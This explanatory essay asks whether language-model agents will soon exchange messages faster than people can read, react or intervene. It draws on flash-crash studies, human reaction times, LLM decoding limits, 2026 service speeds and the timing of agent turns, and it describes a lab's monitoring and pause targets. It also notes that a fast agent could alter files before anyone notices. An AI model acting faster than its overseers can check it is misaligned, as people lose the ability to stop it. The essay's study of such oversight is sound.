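# Will language-model agents come to interact faster than people can follow?

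## What would count as machine speed for language-model agents?

A language model is a program that reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A chatbot uses such a model to answer a question and then waits. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model reads its situation, writes an instruction to other software (to run a search, make a payment or test some code, for example), reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) likens the model to a brain, with perception components that convert information from outside into a form the model can take in, usually text, and action components that convert the text it writes into actions.

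An agent ecosystem consists of many agents with different owners, each affecting what the others do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives an example. Two assistants, acting for different people, try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. They bargain through a third agent, and one pays the other to give way.

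When language-model agents interact without a person taking part, whether anyone could follow the exchange or step in depends on how fast it goes. "Machine speed" usually means too fast for people, but the term is loose because a process can be too fast to read, to react to or to stop. The idea comes from the stock market, where programs have traded with one another for years.

### Crashes shorter than a thought

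On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, summarises the later research as finding that high-frequency trading programs did not cause this "flash crash" but contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances.

Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to watch an event unfold. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; journal version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for much shorter events. They searched prices recorded to the millisecond for multiple stocks on multiple exchanges between 2006 and 2011. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the equivalent upward movement.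 They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about fourteen per trading day. In one crash, a stock lost 14% of its price in 25 milliseconds, through 20 consecutive downward ticks.

The best-known figures from this work are 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes, the durations below which events began to depart from the statistical pattern of ordinary price movements. In that pattern, large moves are rarer than small ones in a regular proportion. Events lasting more than a second followed it, but it broke down as Johnson and colleagues included shorter and shorter events. The count of 18,520 covers all events under 1.5 seconds, so some of them lasted longer than both thresholds.

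Johnson and colleagues compared the 650 milliseconds with the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate, which is about the same. They took the match as a sign that people lose their influence on prices at this point, and suggested that the limit is sharper for crashes than for spikes because most traders own stock and hurry when it falls. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on two numbers being close, and they explained the slower figure for spikes only after seeing the data.

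Who or what produces these events is a separate question. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from a single day, January 28, 2021, which had 492 events. Of those, 444 were in American Airlines stock during a short squeeze (a rush of buying by traders who had bet on a fall).

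Henrichs and colleagues mainly found signs that liquidity, the supply of standing offers to buy and sell near the current price, had run short. The biggest price jumps tended to go with small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling offers widened before an event began. They thought the most likely sequence was that traders cancel their standing offers, leaving a range of prices with no offers, and the next order to trade at whatever price is available goes through on the far side of that range. Because a person can cancel an offer as well as a program can, they concluded that the type of trader does not matter much. They also thought the events were too short and isolated to come from traders reacting to one another, though they did not rule out other mechanisms.

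This weakens the trading case as a precedent for runaway machine interaction, but prices did move by several percent before anyone could have responded. For language-model agents, it is therefore safer to measure speed against what a person can still do about an event, and to argue separately about what caused it.

### What people can do in a second, a minute and an hour

The quickest useful thing a person can do is press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 1,469 adults in New Zealand clicked a mouse as soon as a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and the mouse.

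That task lacks almost everything that makes supervision hard, because the person knows what is coming and has only one possible response. Recognising a problem takes longer, which is why Johnson and colleagues used the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds, though that figure excludes the time needed to move a hand. They estimate that in many areas of human activity, people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically act on it.

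Agents mostly exchange text, however, and people take far longer to read text than to notice a falling price. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At three quarters of a word per token, a rule of thumb for ordinary English prose, that is 5.3 tokens a second, with a range of about 3.9 to 6.7. Training does not help much. Brysbaert cites earlier work showing that nobody reads above 1,000 words a minute, or 22 tokens a second, without severe loss of understanding.

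Working out what a running process is doing and deciding to stop it is slowest of all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company handles this when it trains and tests its strongest models. Automated detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags the activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the work. Together, these targets allow up to an hour between the flag and the pause, though actual times may differ.

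OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, so nearly all of the hour goes on noticing and understanding the problem. OpenAI runs all of the workloads it wants to stop, an advantage few other supervisors will have. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that financial markets have no real-time controller. An ecosystem of agents with many owners has none either, so finding somebody with the authority to stop them could add hours.

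### Three thresholds

These human limits range from a fifth of a second to an hour, a factor of more than ten thousand. A single threshold between human speed and machine speed would hide that range, so it helps to use three.

| Threshold | Crossed when | Human limit | "Routinely" means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Agents produce text faster than the people responsible can read it | About 5.3 tokens a second per reader | On an ordinary working day, the agents write more than those people could read in the day |
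| Reaction | One agent answers another in less time than a person needs to react | About 1 second | More than half of all exchanges in a domain take less than a second |
| Intervention | A chain of interactions has its effect before a person can notice, understand and stop it | Depends on the process; up to about an hour on OpenAI's targets | Ordinary consequential actions take effect first, as a matter of course and not only in accidents |

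A person who spent an entire eight-hour working day reading their agents' output would get through about 114,000 words, or 152,000 tokens. It doesn't matter to the reader whether the text comes from one fast agent or fifty slow ones, but the number of agents greatly affects how soon their output exceeds that limit.

The one-second threshold for reaction is partly a convention. It marks the point at which even an alert person, watching for a simple cue, can no longer respond between two messages. One could argue for a shorter threshold, such as the 213 milliseconds of the button test, but supervising a negotiation involves more than clicking when a light flashes. One could also argue for a longer one, since a person reads only four words in a second and would need 25 seconds to read a 100-word message.

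No fixed speed marks the point at which people can no longer intervene. That depends on whether a chain of actions takes effect in less time than people need to notice it, understand it and stop it, and both times vary. A payment that nobody can recall takes effect at once, while a draft that needs approval has no effect until somebody approves it, however fast the agent wrote it.

Such a draft is also the simplest case of an agent crossing one threshold but not the others. Suppose an agent writes a contract of 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second and then waits for a lawyer's signature. The agent finishes writing in one minute, and the lawyer needs more than nine to read the contract. The agent has crossed the reading threshold, but it is not answering another agent in under a second, and the lawyer can stop the process by not signing.

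Having time to react does not guarantee a good intervention either. Hammond and colleagues describe an incident from the Iraq war in 2003, when an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. A minute is sixty times the reaction limit, so they had time to stop the launch, but it is less clear whether they had time to find out that the system was wrong. This is why "understand" belongs in the definition of the intervention threshold alongside "notice" and "stop".

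### Who expects agents to outrun oversight

Tomašev and colleagues are the most explicit, describing an emerging economy in which agents transact at "speeds beyond direct human oversight". Their argument is about intervention, in the terms used here. They argue that real-time oversight "will often be impossible" because autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

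Tomašev and colleagues also predict that AI assistants will come to react faster when they negotiate. If most people have an assistant that bargains for them, each person gains from one that can try more offers in the time available, which pushes all of them towards faster rounds. They call the result high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading, and think it could become as important to future societies as that trading is now. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because the programs in today's fast markets are far simpler than the AI they have in mind.

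Hammond and colleagues are more guarded. They write that flash crashes differ from other feedback loops in their speed, and that competition forces firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them. From this they infer that "we might expect" more instability in systems with more fast-moving AI agents, but they leave open whether agents built on language models will be that fast. They add that, in some mathematical models, a few fast elements are enough to produce sudden shifts in an otherwise slow system, though they doubt how closely such models fit the real world.

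Others assume that agents are already this fast. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work at the company Fewsats, list speed among the advantages of AI agents in markets. They write that people decide over minutes to days, whereas agents "respond in milliseconds".

That is true of a trading program, but a language model has to write its answer, and writing is slow. A reply of 100 words is about 133 tokens. To deliver it within a second, a model must produce more than 133 tokens a second, even if it starts immediately and does no reasoning first. To fit the same reply into the 25 milliseconds of the crash described above, it would need more than 5,000 tokens a second. Johnson and colleagues offer some support for this objection, although they were writing about trading, before language models of this kind existed. They noted that programs that operate in under a second have to be "relatively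 simple" and cannot call on much memory of the past. An agent that reads a long history and composes a considered answer is nearly the opposite.

The objection is strong against the reaction threshold, at least for agents that answer each other in full sentences. It applies much less to an agent that only has to write "yes." The objection has no force against the reading threshold, which a single agent crosses at six tokens a second. It is weak against the intervention threshold, because even two agents that took ten seconds over every reply would get through 360 replies before OpenAI's one-hour deadline for pausing the work.

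## Why do language models write slowly, and how fast have they become?

Language models write slowly because each token depends on the one before it. They don't have to wait this way when reading, so a model can read a long prompt in a fraction of the time it needs to write a text of the same length.

A model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that its makers set in training. The weights are arranged in layers, and a large model often has between 50 and 100 layers. When a prompt comes in, the software turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through the layers in order. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens, and a second step then updates each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one.

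The software has the whole prompt at the start, so the chips can process all of its tokens in parallel. They fetch a layer's weights from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens. During this stage, which engineers call prefill, the chips also save the intermediate results that attention will need later. Without these results, the model would have to process the entire prompt again for every token of its answer. The amount of saved data grows with the length of the conversation.

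In decoding, the writing stage, the model has to produce tokens one at a time, because each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. Each token takes a complete pass through all the layers, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. In each pass, the chips fetch the weights and the stored context from memory again.

### The lower limit on time per token

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Fetching data from that memory takes much longer than doing the arithmetic, so for a single user the limit is roughly this:

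> time per token ≥ (active weights + stored context) ÷ total memory bandwidth + communication delay per layer × number of layers

The active weights are those the model uses for a given token, measured in bytes. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can fetch per second. The communication delay occurs because a large model has to run on several chips at once. Each chip computes part of a layer, and the chips must combine their results before any can continue.

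Suppose a model reads 100 GB of weights for each token and runs on eight chips that can each fetch 8 terabytes a second. Together the chips fetch 64 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 1.56 milliseconds. If the model has 80 layers and the chips spend 10 microseconds communicating in each, that adds 0.8 milliseconds. If the stored context is small enough to ignore, the total is 2.36 milliseconds per token, or about 420 tokens a second.

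Arithmetic accounts for little of the time a model takes to write a token. A model does about two operations per weight for each token, so one with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, does about 200 billion. Eight chips capable of 4,000 trillion operations a second each would finish these in about 6 microseconds. The rest of the time, the processors wait for data. Prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, is fast because it uses that idle capacity. At full efficiency, the same eight chips would read a 10,000-token prompt in about 60 milliseconds. They would need 24 seconds to write 10,000 tokens.

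Spreading the model over twice as many chips halves the time needed to fetch the weights, but communication between the chips then takes longer. Erdil (2025) models this trade-off in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI. In the simpler version of the analysis, the communication delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. In the example above, 16 chips would then raise the speed from 420 to about 480 tokens a second, but 32 chips would bring it down to 410 and 64 chips to about 310. A model therefore has a top speed on a given kind of chip, however much its owner spends.

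Erdil's equations imply that large models running at that top speed spend about two thirds of the time on communication. Erdil concludes that network delays constrain large services more than memory bandwidth does. Cerebras (2026), whose chips compete with GPUs, attributes the slowness to memory in *How Cerebras serves GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second*, but describes the same point beyond which more hardware makes a model slower. The two accounts are compatible because memory is the main limit with a few chips, and communication becomes the main limit as an operator adds more.

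The 0.8 milliseconds in the example is also optimistic. Erdil makes a more careful estimate using delays from the code of Nvidia's communication library and assuming four exchanges per layer. For eight chips in one machine, that comes to roughly 9 microseconds per exchange and 2.9 milliseconds per token, which would cut the speed to about 225 tokens a second. Engineers can write faster code than the standard library, and Nvidia's newer hardware may have shorter delays, so the communication delay in a well-run service is probably between 0.8 and 2.9 milliseconds per token.

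Larger models write more slowly, but speed falls less than proportionally with size. Erdil calculates top speeds on the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, of 966 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights, 234 for one with 70 billion and 86 for one with 540 billion. As a rule of thumb, time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large writes at half the speed. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and assumes that designers add layers slowly as models grow. Starting from 400 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights, it predicts 135 for 70 billion and 56 for 405 billion, about the speeds Erdil found for leading GPU services in 2024.

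### Why a fast answer costs more

Services process many users' requests in one batch so that the processors do more arithmetic in the time they would otherwise spend waiting for weights. In each pass, the chips fetch each weight once, apply it to every user's current token, and produce one new token per user.

In the simplest case Erdil considers, a short conversation on a single chip, batching users together slows no one down until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. For the chips in the example, that happens at about 250 users. Beyond that, each additional user slows down all the others without making anyone's tokens cheaper.

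Real services slow down well before that point because users share the weights but not the stored context, so the chips have to fetch every user's context on each pass. The table below continues the example, assuming for illustration 1 GB of stored context per user and a rent of $4 an hour per chip.

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens a second for each user | Chip cost per million tokens |
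| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4 ms | 420 | $21 |
| 10 | 2.5 ms | 397 | $2.24 |
| 100 | 3.9 ms | 255 | $0.35 |
| 250 | 6.3 ms | 160 | $0.22 |

Cutting the batch from 100 users to 10 makes each user's answer about 1.6 times as fast and more than six times as expensive. An owner who has paid for chips will usually prefer the larger batch, unless customers will pay a lot for speed. The real trade-off is steeper than the one in the table, because a larger batch also means more data passing between the chips. Erdil finds that, for this reason, fast services often have to use batches so small that much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

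OpenAI's price list gives some idea of where a commercial service sits on this curve. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, GPT-5.6 Sol customers can pay twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the standard speed. That is a good deal compared with the table's upper rows, and it would make sense if the standard service runs very large batches, where extra speed still costs little. This is weak evidence, though, because prices also depend on competition and on how much customers are willing to pay.

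### Ways round the limit

Every way to make a model write faster either gets more than one token out of each pass or shortens the pass. The simplest is to store each weight in fewer bytes, which reduces the data the chips have to fetch but makes the weights less precise.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own, then the process repeats. With the right acceptance rule, the text has the same statistical properties as if the large model had written every token itself. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of passing and the small model drafts four at a time, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes a twentieth of the time of a full pass,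 generation is 2.8 times as fast overall, which would raise the example from 420 to nearly 1,200 tokens a second.

Speculative decoding wastes some computation, because the large model does the full work on drafted tokens that it then throws away. This is harmless when the processors would otherwise be idle, but in a batch that already keeps them busy, checking drafts takes capacity from other users. Speculative decoding therefore helps most in services that have already chosen speed over cost. It also helps more with predictable text, such as routine code, than with prose that could plausibly continue in many ways.

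Sparse models reduce the number of active weights by dividing much of each layer into blocks called experts and using only a few of them for each token. If a model uses one expert in sixteen, a pass for a single user fetches only about a sixteenth of the expert weights. The chips still need enough memory to hold all of them, however, and the saving in fetched weights disappears in large batches because different users' tokens need different experts. Erdil's formula for this assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts. With one expert in sixteen active, a batch of 16 users already needs about 64% of the experts on each pass, and a batch of 100 needs practically all of them. Sparse models still save arithmetic in large batches, so they remain cheap to run, but they lose much of their speed advantage.

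A third approach is to keep the weights in memory on the processor chip. This memory is far faster than separate memory but takes up much more room per byte, so an ordinary chip can hold very little of it. To fit more, Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, the plate that other makers cut into many chips. Each WSE-3 wafer holds 44 GB and can fetch 21 petabytes a second, more than 2,600 times as much as one of the GPUs in the example. It can therefore read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds. Erdil puts the equivalent time for an H100, with 80 GB, at about 24 milliseconds.

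A wafer's 44 GB is still little for a leading model. One with a terabyte of weights would fill 23 wafers. Cerebras assigns each wafer a group of consecutive layers, so only the intermediate results for each token have to pass between wafers. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says the method "scales smoothly with model size". That may be true technically, but the number of wafers and the cost of the hardware for each copy grow in proportion to the model's size.

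Fetching weights is probably no longer the main limit on these machines' speed. Cerebras gives a speed of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 1.33 milliseconds per token. Even if every layer took as long as reading a full wafer, a model with 100 layers would spend only about 0.2 milliseconds of that fetching weights. The rest presumably goes to calculations that must run one after another, to attention and to passing results along. Faster memory alone would not make such a system much faster.

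Prefill does not need this kind of memory because it already keeps ordinary processors busy, so some companies now run the stages on different hardware. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, describes a cloud service that combines GPUs with Cerebras wafers and sends each stage to the hardware that suits it. In October 2026, Gimlet and Cerebras stated a goal of up to 3,000 tokens a second.

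A designer can go further and build the weights into the chip's circuits, so that there are no weights to fetch. Such a chip can be extremely fast and use little power, but it can only ever run one model. Changing the model means manufacturing a new chip, which takes months. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a chip of this kind could be out of date before it left the factory. Models with more weights also need more silicon. Both problems matter less for a small model doing a fixed job than for a leading one.

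Diffusion models start with a block of blanks or random tokens and improve the whole block over several passes, instead of producing one token after another. Suppose the model in the example worked this way and finished a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes. At 2.36 milliseconds a pass, the block would take 76 milliseconds, a rate of about 3,400 tokens a second.

Diffusion models can lose accuracy because tokens settled in the same pass cannot take account of one another. If a sentence could end in either "San Diego" or "Los Angeles", a model that chooses both words at once may write "San Angeles". More passes reduce such errors but also reduce the speed. Diffusion models also need more computation per token. A pass over 256 positions uses capacity that could have given about 250 separate users one token each, while the diffusion model produces an average of eight tokens per pass. On these assumptions,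 it uses about 32 times as much chip time per token as an ordinary model with a full batch. It would still use much less than an ordinary model that serves one user at a time for speed.

### Speeds on sale in 2026

At the start of 2026, very fast writing required a smaller model. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that ran on Cerebras hardware at over 1,000 tokens a second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 68.2 tokens a second at its standard speed, according to Edwards (2026), *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. Its premium fast mode was about 2.5 times as fast, at roughly 170 tokens a second.

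By May the same hardware was running a large model at nearly the same speed. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with openly published weights, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU service and 23 times that of the median provider, which puts them at about 146 and 43 tokens a second. This measurement matters because most other figures for very fast services come from the companies that sell them.

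OpenAI brought this speed to its best public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in August. Its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs the model on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI does not publish the model's size, and Cerebras discloses only that it is too large for one wafer. Cerebras states that the fast version has the same weights and numerical precision as the standard one, so the gain does not come from a smaller or coarser copy of the model. OpenAI offered the preview to selected customers and announced no price.

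The highest speed reported that month was for a far smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them for any one token. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) reports Cerebras's claim that its new machine, the CS-4, runs this model at more than 4,400 tokens a second for each user. The CS-4 combines three improved wafers with a total memory bandwidth of 129.6 petabytes a second, about twice as much per wafer as before, and takes two microseconds to pass data from one wafer to the next. The figure is useful for judging the hardware but gives very little indication of how fast it would run a model like Sol.

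OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was more expensive and, it seems, slower. It came out in September at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Vercel, a cloud company that passes customers' requests on to model providers, listed the model's fast mode at 84 tokens a second and twice the standard price in *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*.

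On October 1, OpenAI made an Ultrafast mode for Astra generally available to customers who build on its models. It runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and writes up to eight times as fast as the standard mode, according to Harris (2026), writing for Nvidia in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. Because that figure is a multiple, the speed in tokens per second depends on how fast the standard mode is. If Vercel's 84 tokens a second was 2.5 times the standard speed, the standard speed was about 34 and Ultrafast would reach about 270. This estimate combines "up to" figures from two companies and could easily be wrong by half.

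By late November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also listed Ultrafast for GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI describes as close to Astra in ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The next day, the comparison site ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed its price as $8 and $40 but did not yet have a speed measurement for OpenAI's own service. The August figures of 750 for a leading model and 4,400 for a small one therefore remain the best guide to the highest speeds.

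| Date in 2026 | Model and service | Tokens a second | Price per million tokens, read / written | Basis of the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | | Press report (Edwards) |
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (smaller model) | Over 1,000 | | Press report (Techzine) |
| May | Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | | Independent measurement |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 | $4 / $20 | Implied by OpenAI's figures |
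| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | Up to about 134 | $8 / $40 | Implied by OpenAI's figures |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | None announced at the preview | Maker's claim |
| August | GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 (small model) | Over 4,400 | | Maker's claim |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | $20 / $100 | Listed by Vercel |
| October | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 8 times standard | | Maker's claim |

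All of these speeds far exceed the 5.3 tokens a second at which people read. The reaction threshold is harder to meet. A 100-word reply takes 2.5 seconds to write at Sol's standard speed and 1.6 seconds at Astra's measured fast speed. On Ultrafast, Sol could write it in 0.18 seconds. So the objection that a leading model cannot write a full reply within a second held for nearly everyone until August 2026. Whether it holds now depends on which service the agent's owner pays for. These times exclude any reasoning before the reply and all delays outside decoding. Even at 4,400 tokens a second, a reply of that length would take slightly longer than the 25 milliseconds of the stock market crash described earlier.

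### Has the frontier become steadily faster?

The table's figures of 68 tokens a second in February and 750 in August come from different kinds of service, so they don't by themselves show a rapid climb. Comparing services of the same kind gives a different result.

Standard speeds for leading models did not rise during 2026. Er states, using speeds reported by Artificial Analysis, that Sol on Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. That implies about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5, the same as Opus 4.6 in February. Er's comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 implies about 150 tokens a second in fast mode, slightly below the 170 of Opus 4.6 in fast mode. OpenAI's fast mode reached at most about 134 tokens a second with GPT-5.6 Sol and was measured at 84 with GPT-6 Astra.

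It is also hard to find a steady upward trend over a longer period. In 2024, leading GPU services ran the largest open model of the time, with 405 billion weights, at about 56 tokens a second. Two years later, the standard speeds of the leading models were between roughly 34 and 68 tokens a second. The comparison is loose because the models are different. Over those two years, users gained a much better model at about the same speed.

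Larger models are the most natural explanation. By the square-root rule, the drop from 134 to 84 tokens a second would fit a model about two and a half times as large, and Astra's price was also two and a half times Sol's. This match is weak evidence, because one of the speeds is a maximum and the other a measurement, the rule is for dense models, and OpenAI may have set Astra's price for reasons unrelated to its size.

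A shortage of chips would have the same effect, because a provider that is short of capacity will put more users in each batch. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises a more consistent speed than the standard service "even during peak demand", which suggests that the standard service slows down when it is busy. If fast-mode customers' traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may handle some of their requests at the standard speed and charge the standard price. Without knowing the sizes of the models and batches, outsiders can't tell how much of the missing speed is due to crowding and how much to model size.

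Providers can also choose to use efficiency gains to lower prices rather than increase speed. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it had made its models more efficient to run, partly with the help of GPT-5.6 itself. It used the gains to cut the price of Luna, its smallest model, by 80% and Terra, its middle model, by 20%. Only Sol, the largest, became faster. In November, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra a fifth below GPT-6 Astra, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results with fewer tokens.

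Writing fewer tokens can save as much time as writing them faster. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks. If that saving applies equally to the tokens the model writes, Astra's fast mode would finish writing in about half the time of Sol's fast mode, even though it produces fewer tokens per second. Tokens per second therefore understates how much faster an agent can finish a task, though it is still the right measure for a message of fixed length.

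The fastest service for a leading model did speed up abruptly, from about 170 tokens a second in February to 750 in August. Most of that gain came from moving the model to a different kind of hardware, which a company can do only once, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from these two figures. Later gains will depend on smaller improvements in communication, drafting and software, and AI now helps with this work. In Harris's article, an OpenAI engineer credits Astra with writing efficient low-level code for Nvidia's chips.

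More customers have gained access to Ultrafast since August, but the widely available version is slower. Ultrafast began as a preview for a few customers, and OpenAI promised to expand it "as capacity grows". By late November, every Astra customer could use a version that runs on GPUs, which OpenAI has in much larger numbers. This version is advertised at eight times the speed of the standard mode, instead of fourteen. More of the faster hardware is coming. Techzine reported that OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras covers up to 750 megawatts of computing power, and Gimlet plans to install another 100 megawatts for its own cloud.

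## How long does one exchange between agents take?

At 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol can write a 100-word reply in under a fifth of a second. The agent that sent the request will wait longer, because the request has to cross a network and the model has to process it. Often the model also reasons at length or calls other software before answering.

### The parts of a turn

A turn runs from the moment one agent's message leaves to the moment the other's reply arrives. Its length is roughly:

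> time per turn = network + queue + prefill + (reasoning tokens + reply tokens) ÷ writing speed + tool calls

The time to first token, the wait before the model produces anything, is made up of the network delay, the queue for room on the provider's chips, and prefill. Reasoning tokens, which the model writes to work out its answer, take as long to write as any others, even though the other agent never sees them. For a tool call, such as a search or a payment, the model has to stop, wait for the result and read it in a new request, so each call adds the tool's running time and another wait for a first token.

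Alderson (2026), in *Making agents fast*, puts one request at roughly 1.6 seconds to the first token, then six seconds to write 600 tokens. The wait is longer for longer prompts and when the provider is busy, though a service can shorten it by reusing stored results for any part of the prompt that the model has already read.

Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra's shortest wait for the first token of an answer as 2.46 seconds, at a low reasoning setting. It also lists a writing speed of up to 54 tokens a second, compared with the 34 implied by Vercel's figure for the fast mode. If 54 is the standard speed, Astra's Ultrafast mode would reach about 430 tokens a second instead of 270.

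How much a model reasons often affects response time more than how fast the service generates tokens. A model that writes 5,000 reasoning tokens before a 100-word reply needs 6.8 seconds at 750 tokens a second, plus the wait for the first token. A model that answers straight away at 53 tokens a second needs 2.5 seconds. Alderson, who speeds up software for a living, admits to constantly overlooking this.

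### Amdahl's law

Making one part of a process faster leaves the other parts as the limit. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, puts a number on this:

> overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

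Alderson illustrates the effect with a 60-second task. The model accounts for 24 seconds, tool calls for 18, suspending and resuming the agent around a human approval for 12, and setting up the agent's computer for 6. A model twice as fast would cut the total to 48 seconds, making the agent only 1.25 times as fast. A model 14 times as fast would cut it to about 38 seconds, and an infinitely fast one to 36. These totals exclude the time the person spends deciding whether to approve.

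Those numbers are made up, but Cerebras has measured the effect for Ultrafast. On July 31, 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office work, and the Ultrafast service finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard one, with no loss of quality. That figure comes from Cerebras, which sells the hardware. OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast gives only the gain in writing speed, up to 14 times. Cerebras also reports a gain of 6.9 times on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, where the model spends nearly all its time generating text.

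If writing really became 14 times as fast and the office tasks ran 5.6 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that writing took about 88% of the original time on those tasks. The other 12% now makes up nearly two thirds of the shorter total. Even if writing took no time, these tasks would finish only 8.7 times as fast as on the standard service. Agents that rely heavily on slow tools will gain much less.

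Nakamura describes an extreme case in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to find a fault in a driver for Intel hardware. The fix changed one line, but finding it took 24 patches to print extra debugging information and 18 restarts of the operating system's core. A faster model would not have shortened the restarts. Torvalds also had to keep the search going, because the AI repeatedly concluded that the problem could not be solved. Nakamura warns that a fast agent with a bad plan can use up tool calls and alter files before anyone sees that it has nothing worth testing.

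Developers can also shorten the other parts of an exchange. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored lower. If Astra's standard speed is 54 tokens a second, it writes no faster than Sol, so the time saved probably comes mostly from using fewer tokens and steps. On a web-browsing benchmark, Astra and updated software around it together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

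### A negotiation in ten messages

Suppose two agents settle a price by exchanging ten messages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) each. Each message has to wait for the one before it, and network delay, queueing and prefill add half a second to each. The table compares 53 tokens a second, about Sol's standard speed, with Ultrafast's 750.

| Writing speed | Reasoning before each message | Time per message | Whole negotiation | Faster than a person can read it? | Reply within a second? |
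| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53 tokens a second | None | 4.3 s | 43 s | Yes | No |
| 750 tokens a second | None | 0.77 s | 8 s | Yes | Yes |
| 53 tokens a second | 1,000 tokens | 23 s | 231 s | Yes | No |
| 750 tokens a second | 1,000 tokens | 2.1 s | 21 s | Yes | No |

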